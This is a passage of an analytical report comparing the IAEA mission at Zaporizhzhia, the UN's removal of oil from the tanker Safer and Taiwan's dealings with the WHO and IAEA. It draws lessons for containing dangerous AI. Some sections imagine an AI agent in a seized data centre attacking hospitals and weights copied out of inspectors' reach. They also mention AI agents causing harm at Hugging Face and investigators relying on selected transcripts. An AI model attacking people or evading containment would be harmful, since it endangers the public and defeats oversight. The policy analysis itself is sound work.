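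The inspectors walk through the reactor halls and control rooms, watch tests of the emergency generators, measure radiation and question staff. On 12 July 2025 they heard roughly 1,000 rounds of small-arms fire from inside the site perimeter and near the training centre, and the next day they found bullet casings around two of the reactors. They could publish this, but they could not order the shooting to stop, send the soldiers away or search the building where the soldiers were staying. If they see that maintenance is falling behind, they can only report it.

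### Where the inspectors could not go

The agency's reports for the summer of 2025 record several refusals in detail.

| Place | When | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Western parts of the turbine halls of all six reactors | June to August 2025 | No sound safety or security reason; armed troops blocked the way |
| Off-site warehouse for spare parts | From 31 July 2024 | None recorded |
| 330-kilovolt switchyard at the neighbouring thermal power station | June to August 2025 | None recorded |
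| Isolation gate of the cooling pond | June to August 2025 | None recorded |
| Training centre, after a reported drone attack | July 2025 | None recorded |
| New dam in the cooling-water channel | August 2025 | Security concerns |

In 2024, troops kept the inspectors out of parts of the turbine halls, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA reports presence of Russian armed troops, military equipment*. The plant has also denied them access to its diesel store (Ukrinform's *Russians deny IAEA team access to spare parts warehouse, fuel storage*). Security staff sometimes prevented plant workers from speaking openly. When the inspectors asked about plans to connect the plant to the Russian grid, its managers said the matter was confidential or that they had no information.

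These gaps limit what the agency can conclude. The inspectors saw no heavy weapons in the areas they visited, but they could not rule them out elsewhere because troops were occupying rooms the inspectors could not enter. They saw spare parts arriving at the on-site warehouses but could not check the larger stock off site.

Oleh Korikov, the head of Ukraine's nuclear regulator, told the IAEA's board that Russia was also blocking changes of the inspection team, according to Khomenko in *Russia Blocks IAEA Rotation and Access at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant, Ukraine Warns*. The IAEA's report attributes the delays of summer 2025 to military activity without naming either side.

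In February 2026, the managers opened one of the closed places, the thermal station's switchyard, to the inspectors. Deminers had cleared it for urgent repairs, and the inspectors then examined the damage. Russia needed the electricity, and the repairs depended on a ceasefire that the agency had negotiated.

### Ceasefires to repair the power lines

Before the war, ten high-voltage lines supplied the plant. By the summer of 2025 it depended on one, the 750-kilovolt Dniprovska line, because a smaller backup line, Ferosplavna-1, had been out of service since 7 May. On 23 September the Dniprovska line failed too. The plant ran its safety systems on diesel generators for the next month, its longest outage of the war up to then.

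Early in October, Russia and Ukraine each told the IAEA that they were ready to repair the lines on their own side of the front, according to its *Update 318* (2025), but technicians could not work under fire. Grossi proposed a two-stage solution, according to an Associated Press report cited in Kikot's *IAEA seeks ceasefire zones to repair Zaporizhzhia NPP power lines* (2025). The two armies would first stop fighting within 1.5 kilometres of the damage to the Dniprovska line, in Russian-held territory. A second ceasefire zone would then protect work on Ferosplavna-1.

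After weeks of negotiation, both governments accepted temporary ceasefire zones at two places on opposite sides of the front line. Each would send its own experts to repair the damage on its side (World Nuclear News' *External power restored to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant after 30 days*). Neither had to admit the other's technicians or settle who owned the plant, and each could describe the arrangement as it liked. The plant's Russian-appointed managers credited "close cooperation" between the International Atomic Energy Agency and Rosatom, and said Russia's defence ministry had played a key role in keeping the workers safe (Reuters' *Repairs begin on Zaporizhzhia power plant lines after ceasefire zones established* (2025)).

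Deminers went in first because both zones were in an active combat area. On 18 October technicians began work on two cables of Ferosplavna-1, according to Xinhua's *Repair work begins to restore power to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2025). On the Dniprovska line, technicians replaced several broken cables and reattached them to the towers while inspectors from the plant watched (Nuclear Engineering International's *Power restored to ZNPP*). The line was working again 30 days after it failed. Ferosplavna-1 still had a damaged stretch about three kilometres from the plant. Under a second ceasefire, deminers cleared that stretch on 7 November, and the next day technicians repaired the cable and restored the connection.

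The two sides have used this arrangement repeatedly since. A third ceasefire in December 2025 allowed more repairs. Fighting cut the backup line again on 2 January 2026, and both governments agreed to let technicians from Ukraine's grid operator repair it. The agency sent a team from Vienna (IAEA's *Update 337*). A fifth ceasefire began on 27 February. The technicians had to take parts from elsewhere in the damaged switchyard, and they restored the line with less independent backup than before (IAEA's *Update 343*).

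Later repairs were harder. The Dniprovska line failed again on 24 March 2026, and the damage was to the section over the river that forms the front line, according to the IAEA's *Update 346* (2026). The line was repaired only in June, under another ceasefire, and damage at a substation still kept it out of use. This left the plant with only the Ferosplavna-1 line, which failed on 20 August. World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* reports that by the time a seventh ceasefire began in early September, the plant had little more than a week's diesel left and its cooling pumps were running only intermittently.

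An eighth ceasefire followed that autumn. On 25 November the plant lost all outside power for the 28th time. Four of its 19 emergency generators started, and the operators shut down two of them to save fuel. They also turned off the heating, although the temperature had fallen to freezing, according to Report.az's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026).

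The ninth ceasefire took effect on 5 December. The plant then had enough diesel for more than ten days, including 100 tonnes from what was reportedly its first delivery since March (Kyiv Independent's *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs*). The agency was negotiating for its staff to escort fuel convoys, oversee unloading and check how the plant used the diesel. This would presumably help reassure Ukraine that the fuel was not going into Russian army vehicles. It would also be the first time the inspectors went beyond observing and helped keep the plant supplied.

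The negotiations have become faster. The first ceasefire began 25 days after the plant lost power, and the ninth began after 10 days. But the repairs have not lasted, because each ceasefire protects a small area only while technicians are working there. The plant lost all outside power 11 times between the start of the war and the end of 2025. It lost it another 17 times in the first 11 months of 2026, according to UA.News' *External power supply has been restored at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2026).

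### Whether the mission reduced the danger

Grossi says the agency's continuous presence has been essential to its efforts to reduce the risk of an accident (IAEA's *Update 310* (2025)). He has an interest in saying so, but the ceasefires are good evidence that the agency's presence helped get the power lines repaired. Russia and Ukraine both said they wanted to repair the lines in October 2025, but neither could do it until the agency had arranged a truce. They might have found another mediator, but it would have needed some way to check the work, and the agency already had people at the plant.

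The inspectors may also have influenced how Russia runs the reactors. All six have been in cold shutdown since April 2024, meaning the cooling water is below boiling point and operators have more time to react if the pumps fail. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency had recommended this for some time. Russia may have had its own reasons, since the plant had been using steam from a reactor and the heating season ends in April.

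The mission has done much less to stop the attacks. Drones killed workers at the plant on 30 October and 9 November 2026, and power failures became more frequent during the fifth year of the war. Nobody can know how many failures there would have been without the inspectors, but the principle protecting the plant's outside power has not deterred whoever is attacking the power lines.

The agency's refusal to assign blame may be part of the reason. UNN's *IAEA is negotiating a ninth truce at the Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026) reports that Energoatom said Russian shelling had cut the line on 25 November 2026. The agency said only that the cause was "reportedly" military activity. An accusation would probably put more pressure on the attacker, but the agency might then lose the cooperation of a government whose consent it needs for the next repair. The inspectors also often cannot tell who fired, because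 they hear explosions from inside the plant and cannot see either army's records.

There is some evidence for the opposing claim that the agency has helped Russia present its control of the plant as normal. In June 2025, officials from the Russian regulator told the inspectors that they were examining two reactors for operating licences, which usually last ten years. The agency recorded the steps of the procedure and said it would follow developments. Its footnote preserved the legal position, but the Russian regulator could still report its work to an international body much as a lawful regulator would. The journey through Russia gave Moscow a similar advantage.

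Ukraine has nevertheless wanted the inspectors to stay. According to the IAEA, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and his ministers expressed strong support for the inspectors' presence in June 2025, which would be unlikely if Ukraine thought the mission mainly served Russia. If the inspectors left, Russian troops would still hold the plant by force, and nobody would report the gunfire or arrange repairs. The mission has made the occupation look somewhat more routine, but that seems tolerable in return for keeping power on at the plant, provided the agency continues to distinguish Russia's control of the plant from Ukraine's ownership of it.

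### A seized AI data centre

Suppose an army captures a data centre in a neighbouring country, and an AI agent there begins attacking hospitals abroad. Both governments agree to admit a technical team from an international organisation. The team could copy much of the IAEA's diplomatic approach, including its carefully worded footnotes, but would lack most of what made that approach useful.

The team would have no agreed technical standard for judging the AI agent's safety. Russian and Ukrainian engineers operate the same type of Soviet-designed reactor and already agreed on what keeps it safe, so Grossi could set out seven requirements within days of the invasion. Somani and colleagues found no such agreement about AI, even among governments and developers that are not at war. The team could determine whether the data centre's cooling worked, but it might have no accepted way to decide whether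 the agent was safe to leave running.

Under a prior inspection treaty, the IAEA had a right to enter Ukrainian nuclear sites and already had cameras, seals and automatic monitors there, which continued to send data to Vienna during the war. It also had lists of the nuclear material that should be at the sites. A team investigating an AI incident would have no inventory of chips or models and no earlier records to compare with what it found. It would have to rely on what the army's technicians chose to show it, as METR's investigators at first relied on transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

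Outsiders can also see much of what goes wrong at a nuclear plant. Ukraine's grid operator knows when a power line to the plant fails because it runs the other end. Satellites photograph damage from shelling, and monitoring stations would detect a release of radiation. By contrast, a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether its machines are forecasting the weather or breaking into hospital networks. The hospitals would notice the attack, but they could not tell from their own records whether the army controlling the data centre had stopped the AI agent or sent its traffic by another route. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies at a nuclear plant, but an army could copy a model's weights onto a drive before they arrived.

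The ceasefires worked partly because a meltdown could contaminate land held by both sides, and because the diesel generators gave the two sides days or weeks to negotiate. The agent, however, might harm only the army's enemies, and it could cause harm within hours, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

The repair arrangement might still be useful if the two governments agreed to cut a data connection instead of restoring a power line. Each would send its own technicians to the equipment on its side. The army's engineers would unplug the data centre's network cables while a telecom company across the front line blocked the same route. Inspectors could watch the links at both ends and confirm that traffic had stopped. Neither government would have to show the other its models or concede who owned the building. The arrangement would contain an agent that ran only in that data centre, unless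 the army had a satellite link that the inspectors did not know about.

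## The oil tanker Safer in Houthi-held waters

The United Nations pumped about 1.1 million barrels of oil out of the Safer, a decaying tanker off the coast of Yemen. It needed permission from two authorities at war with each other, and the negotiations and preparations took more than five years. The pumping took less than three weeks. The United Nations could finish this job, whereas the ceasefires at Zaporizhzhia leave the reactors in place and cutting a data centre's cables would leave the dangerous system in place.

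The FSO Safer is a supertanker built in 1976 and later converted to store oil at sea. From 1988 it sat about eight kilometres off the Ras Isa terminal on the Red Sea, storing crude piped from the Marib oilfields. Maintenance almost stopped in 2015. By then the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, held this coast as well as Yemen's capital, Sana'a, which they had seized in 2014. Other governments still recognised their opponents, who later governed from the southern port of Aden with Saudi support. The ship belonged to a state oil company, Sepoc, so its legal owner and the people who controlled access were on opposite sides of the war.

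Crude oil gives off flammable vapour, so tankers fill the space above it with inert gas to prevent an explosion. The Safer's inert gas system failed in 2017, and its hull was corroding. On 27 May 2020 seawater leaked into the engine room and nearly sank the ship before company divers made emergency repairs.

The United Nations' *World can act now to prevent catastrophic oil spill* (2022) estimated that cleaning up a major spill would cost $20 billion. It warned that 200,000 livelihoods could disappear immediately, and that the nearby ports of Hodeidah and Saleef could close in a country where 17 million people needed food aid. Such estimates were rough. At a UN Security Council meeting in June 2021, recorded in *The situation in the Middle East* (2021), the head of the UN Environment Programme expected port closures to limit food and fuel imports for two to three weeks, while Yemen's ambassador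 said Hodeidah could close for at least six months.

### Three years without an inspection

Both sides formally asked the UN for help in March 2018, according to Security Council Report's *Yemen* (2021). The UN planned to send experts to assess the ship, make light repairs and recommend a permanent solution.

The Houthis approved an inspection in 2019, and the UN sent a team and its equipment to Djibouti, across the Red Sea. Work was due to start on 27 August. As the date approached, the Houthis raised several objections, and the UN sent the team home. Lowcock (2019), then the UN's humanitarian chief, did not describe the objections in *Briefing to the Security Council on the humanitarian situation in Yemen*, but he said the team could return within three weeks if the Houthis allowed it. The UN had experts and equipment in place, but the inspection did not go ahead because Houthi consent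 did not last until the visit.

After the engine room flooded, the Houthis again promised access, and in November 2020 they formally accepted a written scope of work. The UN committed up to $3.35 million. To hire suitable service vessels, it asked the Houthis several times for a letter guaranteeing the mission's security, but got no reply. Dujarric (2021), the UN secretary-general's spokesman, wrote in *Update on preparations of the UN technical mission* that going without the letter would add hundreds of thousands of dollars to the cost. He added that Houthi officials were considering a "review" of their approval and had told the UN to pause some preparations.

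By June 2021 the main obstacle was the scope of the work. The Houthis wanted extensive repairs, but the UN would promise only those that its experts judged safe after boarding. This limit was reasonable because nobody from the UN had examined the ship, which might have been full of explosive gas. But the Houthis would not let the experts aboard without a larger promise. They accused the UN of dropping maintenance it had agreed to in November and of dragging out the talks to use up the budget. Reena Ghelani, a senior UN humanitarian official, told the Security Council that the Houthis always agreed to a mission in principle but were reluctant to give concrete assurances.

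The Council had by then heard 23 briefings on the ship in two years. It had repeatedly called on the Houthis to cooperate, and in a February 2021 resolution it stressed their responsibility for the danger, but these efforts had not got an inspector aboard. The recognised government wanted stronger pressure and accused the Houthis of using the tanker as a bargaining chip, which may well have been true. But the Council had no practical way to take the ship from them, and an armed attempt might have caused it to explode.

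### From repairing the ship to emptying it

In September 2021 the UN put David Gressly, its humanitarian coordinator for Yemen, in charge of all its work on the Safer. His plan made removing the oil the goal, instead of inspecting the ship. A salvage company would move the oil to a safe temporary vessel in an emergency operation of about four months, and the UN would aim to provide long-term replacement storage within 18 months.

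The recognised government had asked for help maintaining the tanker and unloading its oil, according to *Letter dated 3 July 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Yemen* (Al-Saadi, 2020). Gressly's plan added a replacement vessel, which gave the Houthis a reason to agree. AP reported that the memorandum he signed with them on 5 March 2022 committed the UN to provide a replacement "equivalent to the FSO Safer suitable for export". The Houthi authorities would provide "all facilities" for the project and pay nothing. The temporary tanker would stay near the Safer.

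These terms largely removed the dispute over repairs. The Houthis had probably wanted repairs so that they would have a working storage ship, and now they would get one without anyone having to restore the Safer. The UN no longer had to predict how much of the old ship it could fix. It still took a risk by promising to move the oil before anyone knew whether the hull could withstand the operation. When the salvage crew boarded in 2023, it spent the first few weeks on the inspection the UN had sought for years, found the hull thick enough, and pumped in inert gas before touching the cargo.

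Critics quickly pointed out that the deal would benefit the Houthis. Reinl (2022), in *UN-Houthi tanker salvage deal concerns Yemen maritime experts*, quoted Fernando Carvajal, a former UN investigator, who called it "a triple win for Houthis". Ian Ralby, a maritime security consultant, was cautiously optimistic about the deal but said the Safer's replacement would preserve the Houthis' stake in exporting Yemeni crude, which they saw as a possible backbone of their future economy.

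The plan also postponed the question of who owned the oil. In 2021 Yemen's ambassador had backed a proposal to sell it under UN supervision and use the proceeds to pay civil servants. That would have required the two sides to agree on a sale, a bank account and a list of salaries before anyone removed the danger. Under Gressly's plan the oil went to a nearby ship, and each side kept its claim. Old Salt Blog's *FSO Safer No Longer an Environmental Disaster Waiting to Happen* noted after the transfer that the dispute over the oil remained.

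A nationwide truce probably contributed to the success, along with the new design. The truce began in April 2022, a month after the memorandum, and most of the fighting did not resume when it formally expired that October. Hiring a salvage company would have been much harder while the coast was under bombardment.

### Separate agreements with Aden and Sana'a

Gressly secured each authority's agreement separately, without needing them to sign the same document. In early 2022 he met the prime minister and transport minister of the recognised government in Aden, and he also held talks with senior Houthi representatives. United Nations (2022) reported that both authorities supported moving the oil. In September 2022 both also formally accepted the long-term solution, a tanker tethered to a mooring buoy. The Aden government pledged $5 million to the project.

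Other states considered the operation lawful because the government in Aden consented, but it was physically possible only because the Houthis also consented. Legal authority and physical control were similarly split between Ukraine and Russia at Zaporizhzhia. If the Aden government had refused, its refusal would probably also have deterred donors and might have exposed the contractor to lawsuits over the cargo.

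The UN chose words that acknowledged Houthi control of the coast without conceding any right to it. Its documents refer to the "Government of Yemen" in Aden and to the "Sana'a-based authorities", who "control the area where the vessel is located". Dujarric's 2021 note used "Houthi de-facto authorities". The agreement with the Houthis was a memorandum of understanding that set up a "framework for cooperation", and the UN listed it on its website. The UN was asking the Houthis for access to a ship, which did not raise the question of recognition as directly as admitting them to an organisation would have.

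The UN also transferred legal ownership of the replacement ship to Sepoc, which the recognised government owns. But on 17 July 2023 the UN held a handover ceremony aboard the ship with Houthi representatives, and renamed it the *Yemen*. Ratopati's *UN hands over vessel to Houthis*, a Xinhua report, described the event as a delivery to the Houthi group. The ownership papers and the ceremony could have given opposite impressions of who had received the ship.

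### Donors, a contractor and insurers

The UN now had both permissions but lacked money, and the memorandum made the work depend on donors. The original emergency budget was $79.6 million, including $35 million for the salvage and the lease of a very large tanker for 18 months. The estimates rose before work began, and the table shows how far donations lagged behind them.

| Date | Budget | Given or pledged | Shortfall |
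|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | $144 million for the whole plan | $40 million | $104 million |
| March 2023 | $129 million for the emergency phase | $95 million | $34 million |
| August 2023 | About $143 million for the whole plan | Over $121 million | $22 million |

The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which ran the operation, reported in March 2023 that it had received $75 million of the $95 million pledged. The UN sought donations from both governments and the public. It closed the funding gap for the oil transfer by borrowing internally, including $20 million from its emergency humanitarian fund.

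If the clean-up estimate of $20 billion was roughly right, spending $144 million made sense even if it reduced the chance of a major spill by only about one percentage point. But donors took more than a year to provide most of the money. Each could hope that others would pay, and paying was easy to put off because there had been no spill in seven years. The delay was dangerous because, from October, winds and currents made the ship more likely to break up.

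UNDP bought the replacement tanker, then called the *Nautica*, from the shipping company Euronav for $55 million in March 2023. The following month it hired SMIT Salvage, part of the Dutch company Boskalis. SMIT's vessel reached the Safer on 30 May, but the *Nautica* could not enter the area until insurers agreed to cover the operation. Gressly said that working in a war-risk zone complicated the insurance, according to The National (2023). Achim Steiner, UNDP's administrator, said of the insurance that "without it, the mission could not go forward". An insurer could therefore have prevented the operation even though two governing authorities, the UN and a salvage company were ready to act.

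UNDP secured the insurance in June. Pumping began on 25 July and ended on 11 August. The Safer's crew helped, and a Houthi-run committee in Hodeidah provided security.

### The replacement ship after 2023

The transfer removed the main danger, but the *Safer* still contained thick oil residue mixed with sediment. The UN had intended to clean the tanker, tow it away for scrap and connect the *Yemen* to a permanent buoy. The UN suspended this work as costs and security risks grew after the Houthis began attacking commercial ships in the Red Sea in November 2023.

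The Houthis then used the *Yemen* to store fuel. *How a UN-purchased tanker became a Houthi floating storage facility*, first published by Lloyd's List in July 2025, traced at least three transfers of Russian petroleum products onto the ship. One tanker delivered about 410,000 barrels of gasoil, a fuel similar to diesel, in March 2024, and another delivered 460,000 barrels that October. In June 2025 a smaller ship carried some of the cargo ashore at Ras Isa. American air strikes had destroyed storage tanks there in April, which made the *Yemen* more valuable to the Houthis. UNDP was still paying $450,000 a month for the ship's crew, supplies, insurance and oversight.

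UNDP first told the journalists that Sepoc had arranged the transfers and that UNDP had objected to Sepoc each time. Sepoc's lawyers called this "categorically untrue". They said that the company had not been involved with either ship since 2023, that only the Houthis could have arranged the transfers, and that UNDP had in fact complained to the Houthis. UNDP replied that it had "clarified the matter" with Sepoc. The careful wording that had helped the UN obtain consent now made it unclear who should be held responsible for the ship's use.

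It is less clear what happened to the original crude. The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Purloin Crude Oil From UN-Funded Floating Storage Tanker* (2025) reported that the Houthis were siphoning it off, but Lloyd's List described only the withdrawal of imported fuel. The new deliveries do not prove that the crude had been removed, because a tanker of this class can carry about two million barrels in separate tanks. The recognised government has also accused the Houthis of storing smuggled Iranian oil on the ship and planned to ask the UN to investigate, according to Yemen Monitor's *Yemen Demands UN Investigation After Houthis Use “Nautica” Tanker*. The government has an interest in making this accusation, and most of the shipments that Lloyd's List traced were Russian.

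There is no public sign that the clean-up had resumed by 2026 or that the two sides had agreed on who owns the oil. *Tanker Exits Red Sea Dark as China Ship Heads Toward Strait* (Soon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Houthis declared a blockade of Saudi Arabia and attacked Saudi vessels. A salvage company would now find it harder to insure work on the Safer than in 2023.

Ralby still thought in 2025 that removing the oil had been necessary, but he called the operation "poorly thought through" and the ship a gift to the Houthis. His complaint about the ship is largely justified. Postponing an ownership dispute favours whoever physically controls the property, because they can use it while the other side waits for a settlement. The UN might have negotiated limits on new cargo or an end date for its payments, though the Houthis might then have refused to sign. Even so, a storage ship in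 Houthi hands is much less harmful than a million barrels of oil spilled along the Red Sea coast.

### How an AI incident would differ

Negotiators had years to deal with the Safer, even as talks failed, but they might have only hours to contain an active AI agent. The comparison works better for a dangerous model that nobody is running yet, such as one stored on poorly guarded servers after its developer has fled a war. Outsiders might then have months to negotiate its deletion, if they knew it was there.

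Neither side in Yemen denied that the Safer was a hazard, but in an AI incident a de facto authority could deny that it held a dangerous model, and might well believe its own denial.

The oil was also in one place, so SMIT could remove nearly all of it by pumping it out of the Safer. A model's weights may exist in several copies, so moving them to a more secure data centre does not contain the model unless somebody also finds and deletes every other copy.

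The Houthis had their own reasons to prevent a spill, which would have fouled their coast, ruined their fishermen and closed the ports that supplied their territory. Unless an AI agent also threatened the local authority's own power grid, that authority would lose little by waiting and could demand more for its consent.

Something like the replacement ship might help if the authority refuses to shut down the data centre because the same machines process its salaries and phone calls. Outsiders could install clean computers for those services before engineers switch off the old ones. The authority would keep its services, and neither it nor the state claiming the territory would have to settle who owns the building. But the new machines could later run another dangerous agent, much as the *Yemen* took on Russian fuel. The supplier could reduce this risk by providing ordinary processors that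 can handle payroll but are too slow to run a large model.

Responding to an AI incident would also require two permissions and contractors willing to work in a disputed place. Engineers who entered the data centre could face lawsuits from its owner or arrest by the claimant state, and their employer would want insurance against both. An outside body could arrange much of this beforehand by setting up a standing fund, drafting terms for each authority and getting an insurer to commit. The UN's internal loan shows the value of having money available before donors pay. But these preparations would help little if the authority took as long to agree as the Houthis did.

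## Taiwan: disease control and nuclear inspection without recognition

International bodies have had to deal for more than fifty years with the government of Taiwan, an island of about 23 million people that most states do not recognise as a country. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants throughout that time. The World Health Organization (WHO) has given Taiwan more access when Beijing agreed and less when it objected.

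### How Taiwan lost its seats

The government of the Republic of China moved to Taiwan in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war and kept China's seat at the United Nations for another 22 years. On 25 October 1971, in Resolution 2758, the UN General Assembly (1971) recognised the People's Republic's representatives as the only lawful representatives of China. It also expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", Taiwan's president, from the UN and its related organisations. The resolution does not mention Taiwan by name.

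Beijing regards Taiwan as a province of China and holds that UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 settled the matter. In *UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 Brooks No Distortion or Challenge*, Wang (2025), China's ambassador to Canada, called the claim that Taiwan's status is undetermined a falsehood. Taiwan's government considers itself already sovereign under its old name, the Republic of China. It accuses Beijing of "intentionally misinterpreting" the resolution to keep Taiwan out of the UN, according to CNN (2021).

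About a dozen states recognise Taiwan's government. Most others recognise Beijing's but have avoided endorsing its claim to the island. When Canada established relations with Beijing in 1970, it agreed only to "take note" of the claim (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Communique of the Government of the People's Republic of China*, 1970). The United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position, and in 1982 it assured Taiwan that it would not become involved in determining the island's sovereignty (Congressional Research Service, *Taiwan*).

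### The SARS outbreak of 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a coronavirus, emerged in southern China in late 2002. A Taiwanese businessman who had been working there entered hospital in Taipei on 8 March 2003, and Taiwan reported its first suspected cases on 14 March. Taiwan asked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for help, and an American team was working with Taiwanese health officials by 16 March.

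WHO experts arrived on 3 May, 50 days after Taiwan reported its first cases. Beijing announced that it had agreed to the visit. UN News' *WHO team arrives in Taiwan Province to support efforts to combat spread* describes a team of two, sent mainly to improve infection control in hospitals. The article doesn't mention Beijing's agreement, although its headline reflects Beijing's view that Taiwan is a province.

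While Taiwan waited, the disease began spreading in hospitals. By 16 April Taiwan had 27 probable cases, all in people who had travelled to an affected area or had close contact with a patient. CDC's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003) reports that health officials learned on 22 April of seven infected workers at a large Taipei hospital, and later linked cases at eight more hospitals to the outbreak there. Taiwan's total reached 100 around the time the WHO team arrived. WHO took Taiwan off its list of affected areas on 5 July, and four days later the count stood at 671 probable cases, according to CDC's *Use of Quarantine to Prevent Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003). Taiwan eventually confirmed 346 cases and attributed 73 deaths wholly or partly to the disease.

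Taiwanese officials and doctors blamed some of this on Taiwan's exclusion from the WHO. Up to 10,000 Taiwanese a month were returning from the mainland. Dr Chen, a Taiwanese expert, told The Washington Times (2003) that Taiwan had repeatedly asked China which provinces had the most cases. China did not answer. Chen argued that Taiwan would have obtained the data more easily as a WHO member.

This is doubtful for the first weeks, because Beijing was hiding the scale of the outbreak from WHO too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that WHO's response depended on cooperation from the affected areas and that WHO's rules gave it little authority. Taiwan has a stronger complaint about the delay in sending experts, who came to advise on hospital infections and arrived 11 days after the Taipei hospital reported its cluster. But American specialists had been in Taiwan for five weeks before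 that cluster, and the hospital still missed the infection. Taiwan probably lost time and some information because of its exclusion, but the evidence does not show that membership would have prevented the hospital outbreaks.

### The contact point and the email of 31 December 2019

After SARS, governments rewrote the International Health Regulations, the rules for reporting outbreaks to WHO. In January 2009 WHO agreed to exchange notices under these rules directly with a contact point in Taipei. That May, Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, as an observer under the name "Chinese Taipei". Beijing had dropped its objection because Taiwan's new president, Ma Ying-jeou, wanted closer relations with the mainland.

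The observer seat depended on a yearly invitation from WHO's director-general. In May 2016 Tsai Ing-wen became president and declined to endorse Beijing's position that Taiwan and the mainland belong to one China. Taiwan attended the assembly that month on an invitation sent before she took office. It has received none since, though the contact point stayed open.

Taiwan emailed WHO on 31 December 2019, after its health officials read online about a cluster of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan. In the email, which The Hindu printed, the officials mentioned at least seven cases, said that the Chinese authorities believed the disease was not SARS, noted that patients had been "isolated for treatment", and asked for any relevant information. WHO replied that it had passed the message to its experts and, according to Asia Times, that it would not post the inquiry on its internal website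 for member countries. China's disease control agency answered the same evening with a public announcement of 27 cases and no obvious spread between people, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019).

The email became controversial in 2020, when the Trump administration was attacking WHO for its relationship with China. WHO denied that Taiwan had warned it of transmission between people. Taiwan CDC replied in *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020) that any health professional would have understood this from the email's reference to isolation. It conceded that it could not have said so outright, because Taiwan had no cases of its own to study.

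WHO has the stronger argument about the wording, since Taiwan's email asked a question based on public news reports. Taiwan can fairly complain that it got no useful answer. TIME reports that WHO insists it shared information with Taiwan during the pandemic, while Taipei calls its exclusion dangerous for public health. Any harm to Taiwan in the early months is hard to find. It began screening passengers from Wuhan on the day of the email, sent its own experts to the city in mid-January, and had only 267 cases by late March. Other countries may have lost more, because WHO did not post the inquiry, which would have shown them that a neighbour of China with experience of SARS was worried.

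### Nuclear inspections after 1971

The United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment and fuel under a 1955 agreement that let American officials check that Taiwan used them only for peaceful purposes. In 1964 the two governments and the IAEA agreed that the agency would take over these checks. They signed a replacement agreement on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the UN vote. Three days later the IAEA's board adopted a Romanian resolution that recognised Beijing's government as China's representative in the agency.

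IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (INFCIRC/158, 1972) sets out how the inspections work. The agency keeps an inventory of everything the United States has supplied, and Taiwan promises not to use any of it for military purposes. Plutonium and other weapons-usable material that Taiwan produces with these supplies is added automatically. While an item is on the inventory, the United States suspends its own right to inspect it. If the agency can no longer verify the item, it removes it from the inventory, the United States regains that right, and the agency may share what it knows with the United States. Any party can end the agreement with six months' notice, but weapons-usable material produced under it stays subject to inspection until the agency releases it.

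A separate agreement covered the Taiwan Research Reactor, which came from Canada. *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 1969) lists only the agency and the Republic of China as parties, so the United States had no inspection right of its own to fall back on at that reactor.

Beijing's supporters, including Romania, thought that the December resolution ended all this. Telegrams from Romanian diplomats report how the agency's staff justified carrying on. In March the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) wrote that the agency's lawyers considered the earlier agreements valid unless the board decided otherwise. It also claimed that the staff had delayed publishing the three-way agreement until after a board meeting to keep members from debating it. Popescu (1972) reported in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu* that the director general, Sigvard Eklund, said in September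 that he would feel obliged to inspect unless the board or the General Conference cancelled the agreements.

Aninoiu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu*, reported that the agency had scheduled an inspection of the Canadian reactor for 23 to 25 October, mainly at Canada's request. The Romanian Embassy in Vienna wrote in November that the inspectors had found "nothing worrying", but that agency officials expected the reactor to be able to produce 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year within two or three years. By the agency's usual measure, eight kilograms is about enough for one bomb.

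The agency has since found ways to deal with Taiwan's officials without calling Taiwan a state. In IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the director general counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force. A footnote there adds "And Taiwan, China", and the next disclaims any opinion on the legal status of any territory or its authorities. When the agency introduced more intrusive inspections in the 1990s, states accepted them by signing a protocol. Taiwan accepted the same measures in 1998 through an exchange of letters between its nuclear regulator and the agency, according to *IAEA*, by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. The regulator's liaison officer in Austria works from a "Taipei Economic and Cultural Office".

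### The end of Taiwan's weapons work

By 1976, the inspectors had found evidence that Taiwan was trying to produce weapons-grade plutonium and enrich uranium. That September, under American pressure, its leader Chiang Ching-kuo pledged not to build plants for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel (The Diplomat, 2016). The dispute continued after the pledge, and Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, writes that Taiwan tried hard to resist American demands even though it depended on the United States.

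Taiwan's nuclear weapons work ended in 1988. That January, Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a secret CIA informant, left for the United States. American officials then insisted that Taiwan shut down the research reactor and stop the weapons work. Albright and Stricker, in *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, credit American pressure with first limiting the programme and then ending it.

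The IAEA helped expose the activity in the 1970s but could not make Taiwan give it up. The United States could, because Taiwan relied on it for defence and reactor fuel. But the decisive information about the activity in the 1980s came from a spy. An inspection agreement for AI would probably need a partner with similar leverage, since inspectors who find a dangerous system cannot make its owner switch it off.

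### Why the inspections lasted

| | Observer seat at the World Health Assembly | Nuclear inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A yearly invitation | A standing agreement with the IAEA and the United States |
| How it could end | WHO sends no invitation | Six months' notice from any party |
| If the agency withdraws | Taiwan has no substitute seat | American inspection rights revive for listed items |
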